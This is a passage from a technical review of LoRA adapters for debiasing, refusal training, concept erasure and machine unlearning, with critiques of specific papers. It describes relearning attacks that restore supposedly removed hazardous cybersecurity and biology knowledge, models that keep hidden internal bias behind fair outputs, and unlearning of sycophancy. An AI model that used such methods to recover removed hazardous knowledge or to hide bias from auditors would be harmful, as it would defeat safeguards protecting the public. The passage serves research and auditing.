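| Full fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 96.4% | 54.5% | 90% | 79% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 95.2% | 52.9% | 93% | 84% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.6% | 63.7% | 72% | 55% |

With full fine-tuning, DPO raised the gender score by 46.6 points, from 49.8 to 96.4, while BA-DPO raised it by only 4.7 points, 90% less.

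At ten times the full fine-tuning learning rate, LoRA picked up nearly the same bias as full fine-tuning under DPO and avoided slightly more of it under BA-DPO. At forty times the rate, the model learned more of the bias, although θ reached almost the same value. This was due to the learning rate rather than LoRA. Ferrara and colleagues explain that at the higher rate the model changes faster than θ can grow, so it learns part of the bias first.

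The calibration used one seed and one rank, and did not include LoRA at the full fine-tuning rate, which Das and colleagues may have used. It also measures how well training keeps a new bias out, which may be easier than removing an old one. In a separate experiment, Ferrara and colleagues lowered the probability that already biased models gave women's names from 96% to about 50%, but they used only full fine-tuning. With LoRA at rank 32, BA-DPO avoided 95% and 93% of the two shifts on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three seeds.

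### Does low rank help fairness?

Gu and colleagues, whose glaucoma model appeared in the section on costs, argue that a low rank is good for fairness. They think learning separate misleading features for each ethnic group would take a high-rank change, so a low rank pushes the model towards signs of disease that all groups share.

Their experiments cannot test this, because every module had rank 32 and they did not try full fine-tuning. The models had also barely learned the task, answering a yes-or-no question correctly about 53% of the time after training at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵.

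The main result is that giving small groups more weight in training cut the largest accuracy gap between ethnic groups from 3.80 to 1.17 points. Nearly all of the reduction comes from accuracy for Hispanic patients falling from 56.58% to 53.95%. Accuracy for the other groups stayed the same or fell slightly. The percentages fit a test set with 76 Hispanic patients, with 43 correct answers before and 41 after, so the gap shrank because the model got two more patients wrong in a single training run.

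The paper's other method, which penalises the gap directly, was just as erratic. The gap was 2.10 points with a weak penalty, 6.04 with a medium one and 2.01 with a strong one. With so few patients, differences this large can easily arise by chance.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Low rank has worked well for adding one behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Training these models to refuse often makes them worse at mathematics and programming, a loss researchers call the safety tax.

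They trained three models of 7 to 14 billion weights on harmful requests paired with refusals. Another model judged the answers to 310 harmful requests, and tests in mathematics, science and programming measured how much reasoning ability the models had lost. LoRA at rank 1, applied only to the feed-forward matrices, made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did. It kept reasoning scores close to those of the original models, with slight drops in some cases, whereas full fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

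Higher ranks brought no benefit. On the 14-billion-weight model, rank 1 gave the best combination of safety and mathematics, and nearly the best combination of safety and science. Adapting only the feed-forward matrix that expands the vector worked better than adapting all three feed-forward matrices. Adapting sixteen layers in the middle of the model was often enough.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified linear model. If the rank is higher than the new task needs, the damage to the old ability is roughly proportional to

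(rank used − rank needed) / (number of directions the old ability uses)

Suppose refusing needs one direction and the developer chooses rank 9, which leaves 8 spare directions. If the old ability uses 800 directions, the ratio of spare directions to those it uses is 8/800, or 0.01. If it uses only 16, the ratio is 0.5. The theory therefore predicts that LoRA protects complex abilities best. In a test of this prediction, an ordinary instruction-following model was trained to refuse, and LoRA was no longer effective.

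The comparison somewhat favours LoRA, which ran for ten passes through the data while full fine-tuning ran for five. The charts include a result for every pass, so LoRA had twice as many chances to land on a good combination. The tests also used plain harmful requests and left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

Refusing may be an unusually easy behaviour to add. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's vectors often controls it, and the wording of a refusal can be nearly the same for every request. Harmless completions of "She should work as a" and hundreds of similar prompts have to differ from one another, so they may need more directions. The fact that rank 1 is enough to add refusal therefore does not prove that it is enough to remove toxicity.

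Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples, also seems to need little rank. Thinking Machines Lab matched full fine-tuning at rank 1 on mathematics problems. Each attempt earns a single reward, or about one bit of information. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, that makes 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of weights in a rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B. The same reasoning should apply to safety training with a simple reward, though these experiments did not include safety training.

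### Choosing the rank and the learning rate

These findings suggest the following procedure for LoRA:

1. Measure the unwanted behaviour in the original model, along with an ability worth keeping. Set aside some prompts for a final test.
2. Find a good learning rate for full fine-tuning, on a smaller model of the same family if necessary, and note the best result. Multiply the rate by ten for LoRA, or by about fifteen for runs of under 100 steps. Then try rates about three times lower and three times higher.
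3. Adapt all the matrices, or at least the feed-forward ones, and divide the update by the rank.
4. Start with about 32 examples per step and count the steps. A smaller model at a low rank is enough for tuning the batch size, because Lee and Lee found that the best value depends mainly on the amount of data.
5. Compare ranks such as 1, 8 and 64, each at its own best learning rate and with at least three seeds. Choose the lowest rank whose results are as good as the highest rank's, allowing for the variation between seeds.

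Plotting the training loss against the number of steps helps to distinguish a module that is too small from one that has learned too little. In experiments by Thinking Machines Lab, the loss of low-rank modules followed the same curve as that of high-rank ones at first, then kept falling but more slowly. The lower the rank, the sooner this slowdown began.

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to try |
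|---|---|---|
| Every rank lags behind full fine-tuning from the start | Learning rate too low | A higher rate |
| The loss is still falling steeply when training ends | Too few steps | More passes through the data, or smaller batches |
| Low ranks keep up at first, then fall behind high ranks | Module too small | A higher rank |
| LoRA falls further behind as the batch grows, whatever the rank | Batch too large | Smaller batches |
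| The loss matches full fine-tuning, but the behaviour remains on new prompts | Training data too narrow | More varied examples |

A problem may not show up in the loss when the words that matter are a small part of the text, as may have happened with the long blocks in the section on counterfactual text. A developer should therefore also measure the behaviour itself several times during training. If toxicity levels off at 10% with rank 8 and at 2% with rank 64, each trained for enough steps at its best learning rate, rank 8 is too small for that change.

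## Information that stays in the frozen backbone

An adapter with enough rank to change a model's decisions may still leave in place the information that produced the old ones, partly because of where it sits in the model. If a developer adapts only layers 17 to 32 of a 48-layer model, the output of layer 16 doesn't change and reveals as much about a person's gender as before. Adapters in every layer change more of the model's internal vectors, but the vector for the token "she" still enters the first layer unchanged. And if the adversary receives only the final vector, training doesn't penalize gender information in the layers in between.

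Detaching the adapter restores everything the original model encoded. Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove the information either. With the same adversary, it left about as much gender information in the final vector as DAM did.

### What the task gives away

Some information survives under any method because the task needs it. Suppose a model must tell nurses from surgeons, and 80 of the 100 nurses and 20 of the 100 surgeons are women. Even if the model's representation holds only the job, a probe that answers "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon is right about 160 of the 200 people, or 80%.

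He and colleagues give a general formula for this. They measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5. Someone who knows only the job can reach at most

½ + |β|/2

where β is the difference between the groups in how common the job is. Here 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, so β is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8. In this example, leakage of 80% would therefore be no sign that the adapter had failed.

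Reducing the probe's accuracy to 50% would make the job predictions less accurate. The vectors of women and men would need the same distribution, so any classifier that used them would have to answer "nurse" equally often for both groups. If it did so for 50 of the 100 women and 50 of the 100 men, it would call at least 30 of the 80 female nurses surgeons and at least 30 of the 80 male surgeons nurses. Its accuracy couldn't exceed 70%, and no other share of "nurse" answers would raise that limit. If it made only those 60 mistakes, it would label every male nurse correctly but 30 of the 80 female nurses wrongly, so anyone who knows a person's true job could still infer something about their gender from its answer.

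This limit has nothing to do with freezing the backbone. It applies equally to a model trained from scratch.

### A mortgage test with equal approval rates

Surviving information matters most if it can still change a decision. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested whether it can by creating 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with White people and the other a name associated with Black people. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 48 layers, had to answer A to approve an application or B to deny it.

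The model approved 409 applications with White-associated names (27.27%) and 407 with Black-associated names (27.13%). Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, and it approved the application with the White-associated name in 12 of them and the other in 10. With so few differing pairs, a true gap of more than about 0.8 percentage points is unlikely for applications of this kind. The model approved more applicants as credit scores rose, so it wasn't answering at random.

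Tripathy and Buckmann then took the vector at the last token, where the model produces its answer, at each layer. They subtracted the White-name vector from the Black-name vector in each pair and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

They interpret the growth as amplification of a racial signal and the final drop as a fail-safe, but both interpretations are open to doubt. The difference was about 1% of the size of the applicants' vectors at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of the growth may reflect the vectors' overall growth. The drop may come from rescaling, since the Hugging Face software they used normally rescales the last layer's vector before returning it. The vectors within a pair also pointed in slightly less similar directions in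 the last layer than before, which is hard to reconcile with a fail-safe that removes the difference there.

The more important experiment was activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's representation while it runs. If h is the representation and μ the average difference at that layer, the model continues with

h + αμ

where α is the strength. Subtracting αμ instead moves an applicant the other way, towards the White-name average. Tripathy and Buckmann took 100 of the pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with White-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. They steered the 32 towards the Black-name average. In layers 18 to 24, a strength of 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Steering in early or late layers had little effect.

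Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether late layers were insensitive because their larger differences were only noise. They took the differences from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The difference from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10, so it isn't just noise. But this doesn't show that the signal became more potent in later layers, because their formula uses the vectors at their original lengths, and a longer vector has a larger effect at the same strength.

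### Placebos, direction and other models

Changing any name might alter a model's vectors enough to affect its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann tested this with placebo pairs, whose names both came from the same racial group. The resulting difference vectors were much shorter, and steering with them reversed far fewer approvals. This suggests that changing a name isn't enough by itself to produce the original effect. A stricter placebo would scale these vectors to the length of the original one, so that both steer with equal strength. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report doing this.

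Steering approved applicants with Black-associated names towards the White-name average changed far fewer decisions than steering approved applicants with White-associated names the other way. Steering denied applicants in either direction produced hardly any approvals. The contrast between the two approved groups is some of the best evidence in the study, because if steering had merely broken the model, it should have done so in both directions.

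These results do not show that the models have a hidden bias against applicants with Black-associated names. Qwen2.5-14B also had equal approval rates and a growing internal difference, but the asymmetry was in the opposite direction. Steering worked best on applicants with Black-associated names, and in later layers than in Gemma. Llama-3.1-8B had the same two features, but steering produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where steering had an effect, the answers A and B together had less than half of the probability, so the model was no longer properly answering the question.

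Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for the racial signal with sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into separate features, but found no feature that represented race. The signal may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small. They report that slight retraining can bring the bias back into the model's decisions.

### Forty times the natural difference

The main objection is to the strength of the steering. A strength of 1 moves the average White-name vector to the Black-name average, the same shift that changing the name produces on average. A strength of 40 moves it forty times as far. If the difference between the two averages is 1% of the size of the whole vector, a strength of 40 shifts the vector by about 40% of its size, far more than any name in the experiment does. The lowest nonzero strength tested was 5.

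Suppose, for example, that one entry of the vector is 0 for White-associated names and 1 for Black-associated names, and that a later neuron outputs the entry minus 5, or 0 if that is negative. The neuron therefore outputs 0 for every real applicant. Steering at a strength of 40 raises the entry from 0 to 40 and the neuron's output to 35. If this output pushes the model towards denial, the decision flips, even though race has never affected a real decision through this neuron.

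Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this worry is realistic. They found that several common interventions, including ones that add the difference between two averages, move representations outside their natural range. This is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the unnatural part, but it is misleading when the change activates pathways that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

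How often that happens is hard to measure in a real model because nobody knows the true mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. Measuring how far an intervention had moved a vector from its natural neighbours was a poor way to find the misleading interventions. A better test held later neurons within the range they have on ordinary inputs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. In the toy example, this would keep the neuron at zero, which would remove the flip. The test was less reliable when every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unnatural.

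Liu and Chen also applied the test to the original models, with nothing planted. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but that experiment was designed to find such cases. It searched for a direction that would change the answer after ruling out the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The low figures are only partly reassuring for the mortgage study, because Liu and Chen added average differences at strengths of up to 5, not the mortgage study's 40. Nobody appears to have run their test on the mortgage decisions.

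The mortgage study shows that Gemma retains a direction related to race and that someone who can alter the model's internals can use that direction to overturn approvals. The equal approval rates suggest that race has little influence on the model's ordinary decisions, and the study doesn't establish that it has any.

### Hiding without an adapter

Tripathy and Buckmann tested Gemma without an adapter, as Google released it after training it to follow instructions and avoid harmful stereotypes. They couldn't tell which stage of training led Gemma to treat the two groups equally, because the version before instruction training approved every application. But the result means that a model can keep information about an attribute that doesn't show in its decisions, even when its developer was free to update all the weights.

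*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found something similar in models that describe pictures. When a worker's gender was unclear, the models encoded a florist, a nurse or a preschool teacher as female, yet some or most of the models answered "male" when they had to choose. The pattern existed before instruction training, and the training made it stronger.

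Removing such information completely may not be desirable. According to *Aligned but Blind* (2025), training that suppresses the concept of race can make a model worse at noticing bias. A bank that wants its model to spot racially discriminatory wording in a loan officer's notes, for example, needs that model to be able to represent race.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Adversarial training gives no guarantee that an attribute is gone. Linear concept erasure does give one, for a limited class of probes. LEACE, its best-known method, needs no gradient training, only a set of vectors with labels for the attribute. For an attribute with two groups, it replaces a vector x with

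x − s(x)α, where s(x) = αᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) / (αᵀΣ⁻¹α)

Here α is the difference between the two groups' average vectors, m is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The number s(x) measures how far x leans towards one group, taking those correlations into account.

Suppose a vector has two entries, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The groups' averages differ by 1 in the first entry and are equal in the second, so α is (1, 0). The formula then gives s(x) = x₁ − 0.8x₂. For the vector (1, 0.5) this is 0.6, so LEACE changes the vector to (0.4, 0.5). Setting the first entry to 0 would have given (0, 0.5). LEACE keeps the 0.4 because it is the value of the first entry predicted from the second (0.8 × 0.5), and the second entry has the same average in both groups.

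The two groups' averages are now equal, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. *LEACE* proves that the formula achieves this with the smallest possible average change to the vectors. The guarantee holds exactly on the data used to fit the formula but only approximately on new data.

In a test on a set of biographies, LEACE edited the last-layer vectors of a frozen BERT so that a linear probe could predict gender no better than chance. An occupation classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised the right occupation fell from 19.8 to 8.4 points. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened to 15.8 points. About two thirds of the improvement in fairness was lost, although the vectors hadn't changed. Publishing edited vectors therefore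 doesn't guarantee that a classifier someone else trains on them will be fair.

Non-linear probes are the larger problem. He and colleagues applied LEACE to celebrity photographs that four pre-trained image models had turned into vectors, with 85 pairs of a task and an attribute to hide. These are the average results for the hidden attribute:

| Probe after LEACE | AUROC (chance is 0.5) |
|---|---|
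| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new photographs | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new photographs | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The first row is true by construction, so an auditor learns nothing from it. The last row shows that the attribute was still easy to read.

On the chest X-rays from the section on hiding attributes, the AUROC for detecting chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis was still 0.771 after LEACE. Another linear method, which subtracts the average effect of the attribute from each vector, made chest tubes easier for small neural networks to detect within a diagnosis than they were in the original vectors.

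Like an adapter, LEACE at the last layer leaves the backbone unchanged, and an operator can switch it off. *LEACE* also describes concept scrubbing, which applies the method at every layer. It fits and applies the formula at the first layer, computes the next layer from the result, and repeats this through the last layer. *LEACE* tested scrubbing only on part of speech, such as noun or verb. Scrubbing it raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing random directions left the error at 0.69, so language models evidently depend on part-of-speech information. The paper did not test how much they would lose without gender or race, and a network trained with such scrubbing in place might learn to encode the attribute non-linearly.

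*MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering used to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE, in which the vectors have a mean of zero and uncorrelated entries of equal variance. This kind of deletion can also leave the outputs largely unchanged. *Fair on the Surface* (2026) removed the gender direction from the representations of language models that recommend products or media. This reduced the internal difference between women and men, but the difference in recommendations did not fall correspondingly. Later layers may have used information in other directions.

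### Detecting a shift from hidden states

Probing and steering take time to set up for each attribute. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, propose a quicker check that compares a model with an earlier version of itself. The vectors of two versions aren't directly comparable, because training can move all of them. The method therefore describes each sentence by how similar its vector is to those of 1,000 fixed "anchor" sentences in the same model. It then works as follows:

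1. It takes sentences about a social group, along with positive sentences such as "This person is trustworthy" and negative ones such as "This person is unreliable".
2. In each version of the model, it subtracts the group's average distance to the positive sentences from its average distance to the negative ones.
3. It subtracts the earlier version's result from the later one's.

Suppose the group is at a distance of 3 from the positive sentences and 4 from the negative ones in the original model. Subtracting the first distance from the second gives 1. After further training the distances are 3.6 and 3.5, which gives −0.1. The shift is −1.1, so the group has moved towards the negative sentences.

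Jeliński and colleagues trained versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on harmful and harmless text, and blended them to get intermediate versions. They compared the shift with the change in bias on three benchmarks that score the models' outputs. The two were significantly correlated in 15 of 18 settings. The shift detected versions whose bias had increased with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.99. Measuring the shift took about three minutes per model, while the benchmarks took between 9 and 156 minutes.

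For an adapted model, the reference is always available, because the operator can detach the adapter. But the method worked less well with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and two of the three settings without a significant correlation were Gemma models with LoRA. The experiments tested whether the method detects added bias, but not whether it can distinguish a debiasing adapter that removes a stereotype from one that only hides it.

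A small shift doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. The original model may already have been biased, and a developer could train a model to keep the shift small without making its answers fairer. Jeliński and colleagues therefore recommend using the method in addition to output tests.

### An order for the tests

Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators require tests of a model's internals as well as its outputs. Internal tests are harder to interpret, so it makes sense to test outputs first, then use probes, then interventions.

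1. **Outputs.** The developer runs matched pairs like those in the mortgage study and counts the pairs with different decisions. On real cases with known outcomes, the developer also compares error rates between groups. Some models fail at this stage. An audit that Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes found that models from three firms recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Simply telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals. Problems like this need fixing before anyone examines the internals.
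2. **Probes.** The developer trains new, non-linear probes on vectors from below the first adapter, from between the adapters and from the final layer. Each result needs two comparisons: with what the task label alone reveals, and with the same probe's results among people who share a task label. Repeating the probes with the adapter detached shows how much it was hiding.
3. **Interventions.** If a probe finds the attribute, the developer can test whether it affects decisions by steering both groups in both directions. The strength should start at 1 and rise slowly. Placebo vectors need the same length as the real one, and the developer should check that the model still gives sensible answers. Holding later neurons within their natural range helps to expose flips that depend on unnatural activity.

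A decision that flips at a strength of 1 or 2 suggests that the attribute could change the outcome of close cases in ordinary use. A decision that flips only at 40 is mainly a concern if outsiders can access the model's internals. In that case, the developer should also run a relearning test.

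## Removing stored knowledge with an adapter

A developer may have to remove something a model learned in training, such as a person's address, the text of a novel or knowledge useful for building weapons. Machine unlearning aims to make the model act as if it had never seen that material. It usually needs two collections of text: a forget set with what the model should lose, and a retain set with similar material it should keep. Training then minimises

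L_forget + λL_retain

where λ sets how much keeping counts relative to forgetting. L_retain is usually the ordinary penalty −ln(p) on the retain set. The simplest L_forget, known as gradient ascent, is the same penalty on the forget set with its sign reversed. It has no natural stopping point. Lowering the probability of a correct word from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the loss as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.01, so training keeps pushing after the answer is gone and can ruin the rest of the model. LUNE and BLADE, two methods that use LoRA, replace this loss with safer ones.

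### LUNE: training on false answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LUNE*, train a LoRA module on questions x paired with false answers y⁻. The loss is the average of

−ln P(y⁻ | x)

For "What is the capital of France?", y⁻ might be "The capital of France is Lyon". Minimising the loss makes y⁻ more likely, although Liu and colleagues describe it as making y⁻ less likely. As the probability of "Lyon" rises, the probability of "Paris" must fall. LUNE therefore trains the model to give a false answer, whereas if a model had never been trained on text about France, nothing in its training would make it favour Lyon. LUNE trains without a retain set, but general performance helps determine when training stops.

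They tested Llama-2 7B on KnowUnDo and Mistral 7B on the other three data sets. All figures are percentages.

| Data set | Facts to forget | Facts gone: full fine-tuning | LUNE | Gone when rephrased: full fine-tuning | LUNE | General ability kept: full fine-tuning | LUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDU-RELAT | Invented relationships | 88.7 | 91.2 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 90.2 | 95.1 |
| RWKU | Real-world facts | 85.1 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 79.4 | 89.4 | 93.7 |
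| KnowUnDo | Private information | 89.0 | 91.8 | 80.2 | 83.9 | 91.5 | 95.6 |
| TOFU | Invented authors | 86.4 | 89.0 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 89.9 | 94.4 |

LUNE did better than full fine-tuning throughout, but LoRA may not be the reason. Liu and colleagues also ran an older method that trains on negative examples, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. The LoRA version scored 1.3 to 2.3 points lower on removing facts and about one point lower on keeping general ability. However, it used the same settings as the full fine-tuning version, so its learning rate may have been too low. LUNE's advantage could come from its more varied false answers and its stopping rule.

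Between 16% and 21% of the rephrased questions still elicited the fact. The success rate counts any answer that omits the fact as a success. On RWKU, it was 88.5% when the training answers were clear contradictions and 78.0% when they were hedged ones. It was still 65.3% when they were irrelevant remarks such as "France has many important cities", so a model can evidently do fairly well on this test by learning to give off-topic answers.

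Another test measures how accurately someone can tell from the model's outputs whether a text was in its training data. Accuracy was 17% to 19% with LUNE and 24% to 28% with full fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues treat lower as better. But if half the texts came from the training data, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Someone could then reverse every guess against LUNE and be right more than 80% of the time.

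LUNE's results improved as the rank rose from 2 to 16 and barely changed at 32. Liu and colleagues conclude that ranks 2 and 4 have too little capacity. However, they normally set α equal to the rank, which cancels LoRA's division by the rank. If they kept this rule in the comparison, training also took larger steps at higher ranks, the same problem as in the toxicity experiment in the section on rank.

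### BLADE: forgetting within a budget

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, make the model uncertain instead of wrong. For each token in the forget set, the loss is

max(0, 0.7 ln V − H)

V is the size of the vocabulary, and H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the prediction spreads over possible tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000, so the threshold is 0.7 × 10.37 = 7.26, the entropy of an even choice among about 1,400 tokens. A fairly confident prediction with an entropy of 1 has a loss of 6.26. Once the entropy reaches 7.26, the loss for that token is zero and no longer affects training.

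BLADE treats retention as a constraint: the loss on the retain set must stay below a budget ε. Training repeats three steps:

1. The inner level trains the LoRA module on the retain set for three quick steps, to repair any damage.
2. The outer level takes one slower step to minimise L_forget + λr + (ρ/2) max(0, r)², where r is the retain loss minus ε.
3. If r is positive, λ rises by ρr. If r is negative, λ falls, but only a tenth as fast.

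If λ is 1, ρ is 0.1 and the retain loss is 0.5 over budget, λ rises to 1.05. If the loss is 0.5 under budget at the next step, λ falls only to 1.045, so most of the extra protection for retained knowledge remains.

Each score below combines forgetting and retention on a scale from 0 to 1, and a poor result on either lowers it sharply. The TOFU tests used Llama-3.2-1B, and the others used Llama-2-7B. The retrained model's training data excluded the forget set.

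| Forget set | Retrained model | Best other method | BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1% of questions | 0.655 | 0.690 | 0.808 |
| TOFU, 5% | 0.676 | 0.740 | 0.800 |
| TOFU, 10% | 0.677 | 0.797 | 0.803 |
| MUSE Books (Harry Potter) | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.818 |
| MUSE News (BBC articles) | 0.660 | 0.577 | 0.544 |
| KnowUndo, copyright | 0.468 | 0.461 | 0.477 |
| KnowUndo, privacy | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.605 |

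BLADE outscored the retrained model on six of the seven tasks, although the retrained model is the target for unlearning. On the smallest TOFU task, the retrained model gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.166, and BLADE gave them 0.002. BLADE sometimes answers questions about forgotten material with meaningless strings of tokens, from which a user could infer what the developer removed. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that an obvious non-answer is safer than a plausible false answer, and that a developer can replace the meaningless output with "I don't know".

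On MUSE News, the one task where BLADE came second, it was more stable than the winner, PDU. When the forget set was four times as large, and when four removal requests arrived one after another, BLADE's score stayed between 0.523 and 0.552, while PDU's fell almost to zero. BLADE also needed only 19 GB of memory on MUSE, about half as much as the next-lowest method, although it took longer to train.

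### The relearning test

All these scores measure what a model answers straight after unlearning. A relearning test checks whether the material is still in the weights:

1. The tester divides the unwanted facts into two parts, chosen so that knowing one part helps little with the other.
2. The developer's method unlearns both parts.
3. The tester trains the model briefly on one part.
4. The tester asks about the other part.

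If the model can again answer the last questions, which the brief training did not include, it probably still held the answers. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B with multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, where chance is 25%. The original model answered 57.6% correctly. One unlearning method reduced this to 27.3%, but relearning raised it to 55.8%.

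LUNE's evaluation has no relearning test. For BLADE, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained the unlearned models for one epoch on the TOFU forget set. BLADE's combined score fell by 69% on average (a score of 0.80 would drop to 0.25), and PDU's fell by 61%. But the training covered the same questions as the test, so the models may have learned some of the answers from scratch. Giving the retrained model the same training would show how many.

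Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, avoided this problem by training on 20 TOFU examples and testing on others. They report substantial recovery for all fourteen unlearning methods tested. On Llama-3.2-1B, the average overlap between the models' wording and the correct answers was 0.41 after relearning. But Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.38 for a model of the same kind retrained without the answers. Much of the overlap must therefore come from general phrasing, so 0.41 is weak evidence that the facts returned, and the multiple-choice results are more convincing.

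Removed knowledge can also return when no one is trying to recover it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that later training on text with a sentence structure similar to the forgotten text restored more of the knowledge than training on text about the same topic. A developer should therefore repeat the test with the kind of data customers are likely to fine-tune on.

The test is informative for an adapter only if the adapter stays attached or the developer has merged it into the model, because detaching it restores the original model.

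### Why the material comes back

Xiao and colleagues looked for the directions in which a model's vectors vary most across the forget set. A few of these directions, the dominant components, account for most of the variation, and many minor components account for the rest. The dominant components mostly carry patterns that many texts share. Unlearning changed them most, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change in the minor components.

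For example, suppose unlearning lowers a dominant component from 10 to 2 and relearning raises it to 9.5. Relearning restores 7.5 of the lost 8, or 94%. If a minor component goes from 1 to 0.2 and then to 0.3, relearning restores 0.1 of the lost 0.8, or 13%.

In a simplified linear model of training, the restored share of a component after T steps is about

1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the component's variance and c is a constant. When relearning has restored 90% of one component, it has restored only about 21% of another with a tenth of the variance. The second would need ten times as many steps to reach 90%. By this formula, changing minor components delays recovery without preventing it, though Xiao and colleagues also argue that noise in the training signal would stop an attacker from restoring them reliably.

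Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average direction and the leading components from each vector before calculating the forget loss. They combined MCU with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original directions, and with CIR, which removes dominant components from the gradient. The figures are the percentages of hazardous questions answered correctly.

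| Method | Cybersecurity: unlearned | Relearned | Biology: unlearned | Relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| With MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU made little difference by itself. But CIR also avoids dominant components, so its success supports the same explanation. A control experiment supports it too. When CIR was combined with subtracting 32 random directions instead of the 32 leading ones, relearned accuracy on cybersecurity was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone. The combined method lowered accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.7%.

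### RepSelect: knowledge and tendencies

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, apply a similar idea in a single change to the weights. RepSelect works as follows:

1. It trains a temporary LoRA module on the forget set to bring out the unwanted behaviour.
2. With the module attached, it calculates the forgetting gradient for each feed-forward matrix.
3. It shrinks the 512 strongest directions in this gradient. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest of the 512 keeps 5% of its size.
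4. It changes the backbone's weights once, using the reduced gradient, and discards the LoRA module.

The adapter only helps to locate the behaviour. The edit itself is in the backbone, so nobody can undo it by detaching a module.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three kinds of knowledge (hazardous biology, cybersecurity and facts about real people) and two tendencies. The tendencies were giving abusive answers about animals and sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with whatever they say. Removing a tendency requires closely matched retain examples, because the model should still respond to the same prompts, but in a better way. Each unwanted answer in these data sets therefore has a harmless counterpart with the same prompt or a similar context.

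Across three models and all five data sets, RepSelect lowered the probability of unwanted answers, measured after relearning, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods. Every method had to stay within the same limit on changes to the model's predictions for ordinary text. The ratios are large partly because the other methods achieved little.

Those methods had different problems removing knowledge and removing tendencies. On hazardous biology with Llama-3.1-8B, they barely reduced the probability of the answers before reaching the limit. On animal abuse, they matched RepSelect at first, but relearning completely reversed their effect.

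RepSelect's effect on tendencies was also less resistant to relearning. On Llama-3.1-8B, relearning raised the average per-token probability of the biology answers from 0.017 to 0.033, and that of the abusive answers from 0.128 to 0.178, which is only about 13% below the original model's. Sondej and colleagues point out that small reductions multiply over a long answer, since 0.87⁵⁰ is about 0.1%. But that figure applies to one exact 50-token answer, and a model can be abusive in many other words.

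The paper explains the need for the temporary LoRA module by saying that a model answers factual questions readily but normally suppresses harmful tendencies. Without the module, unlearning may therefore change harmless representations instead. Leaving it out made no difference for biology and cybersecurity, but reduced the effect by 14% to 66% for the two tendencies and for facts about real people. The explanation covers only part of this result, because facts about real people are knowledge rather than a tendency.

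### Is the small module to blame?

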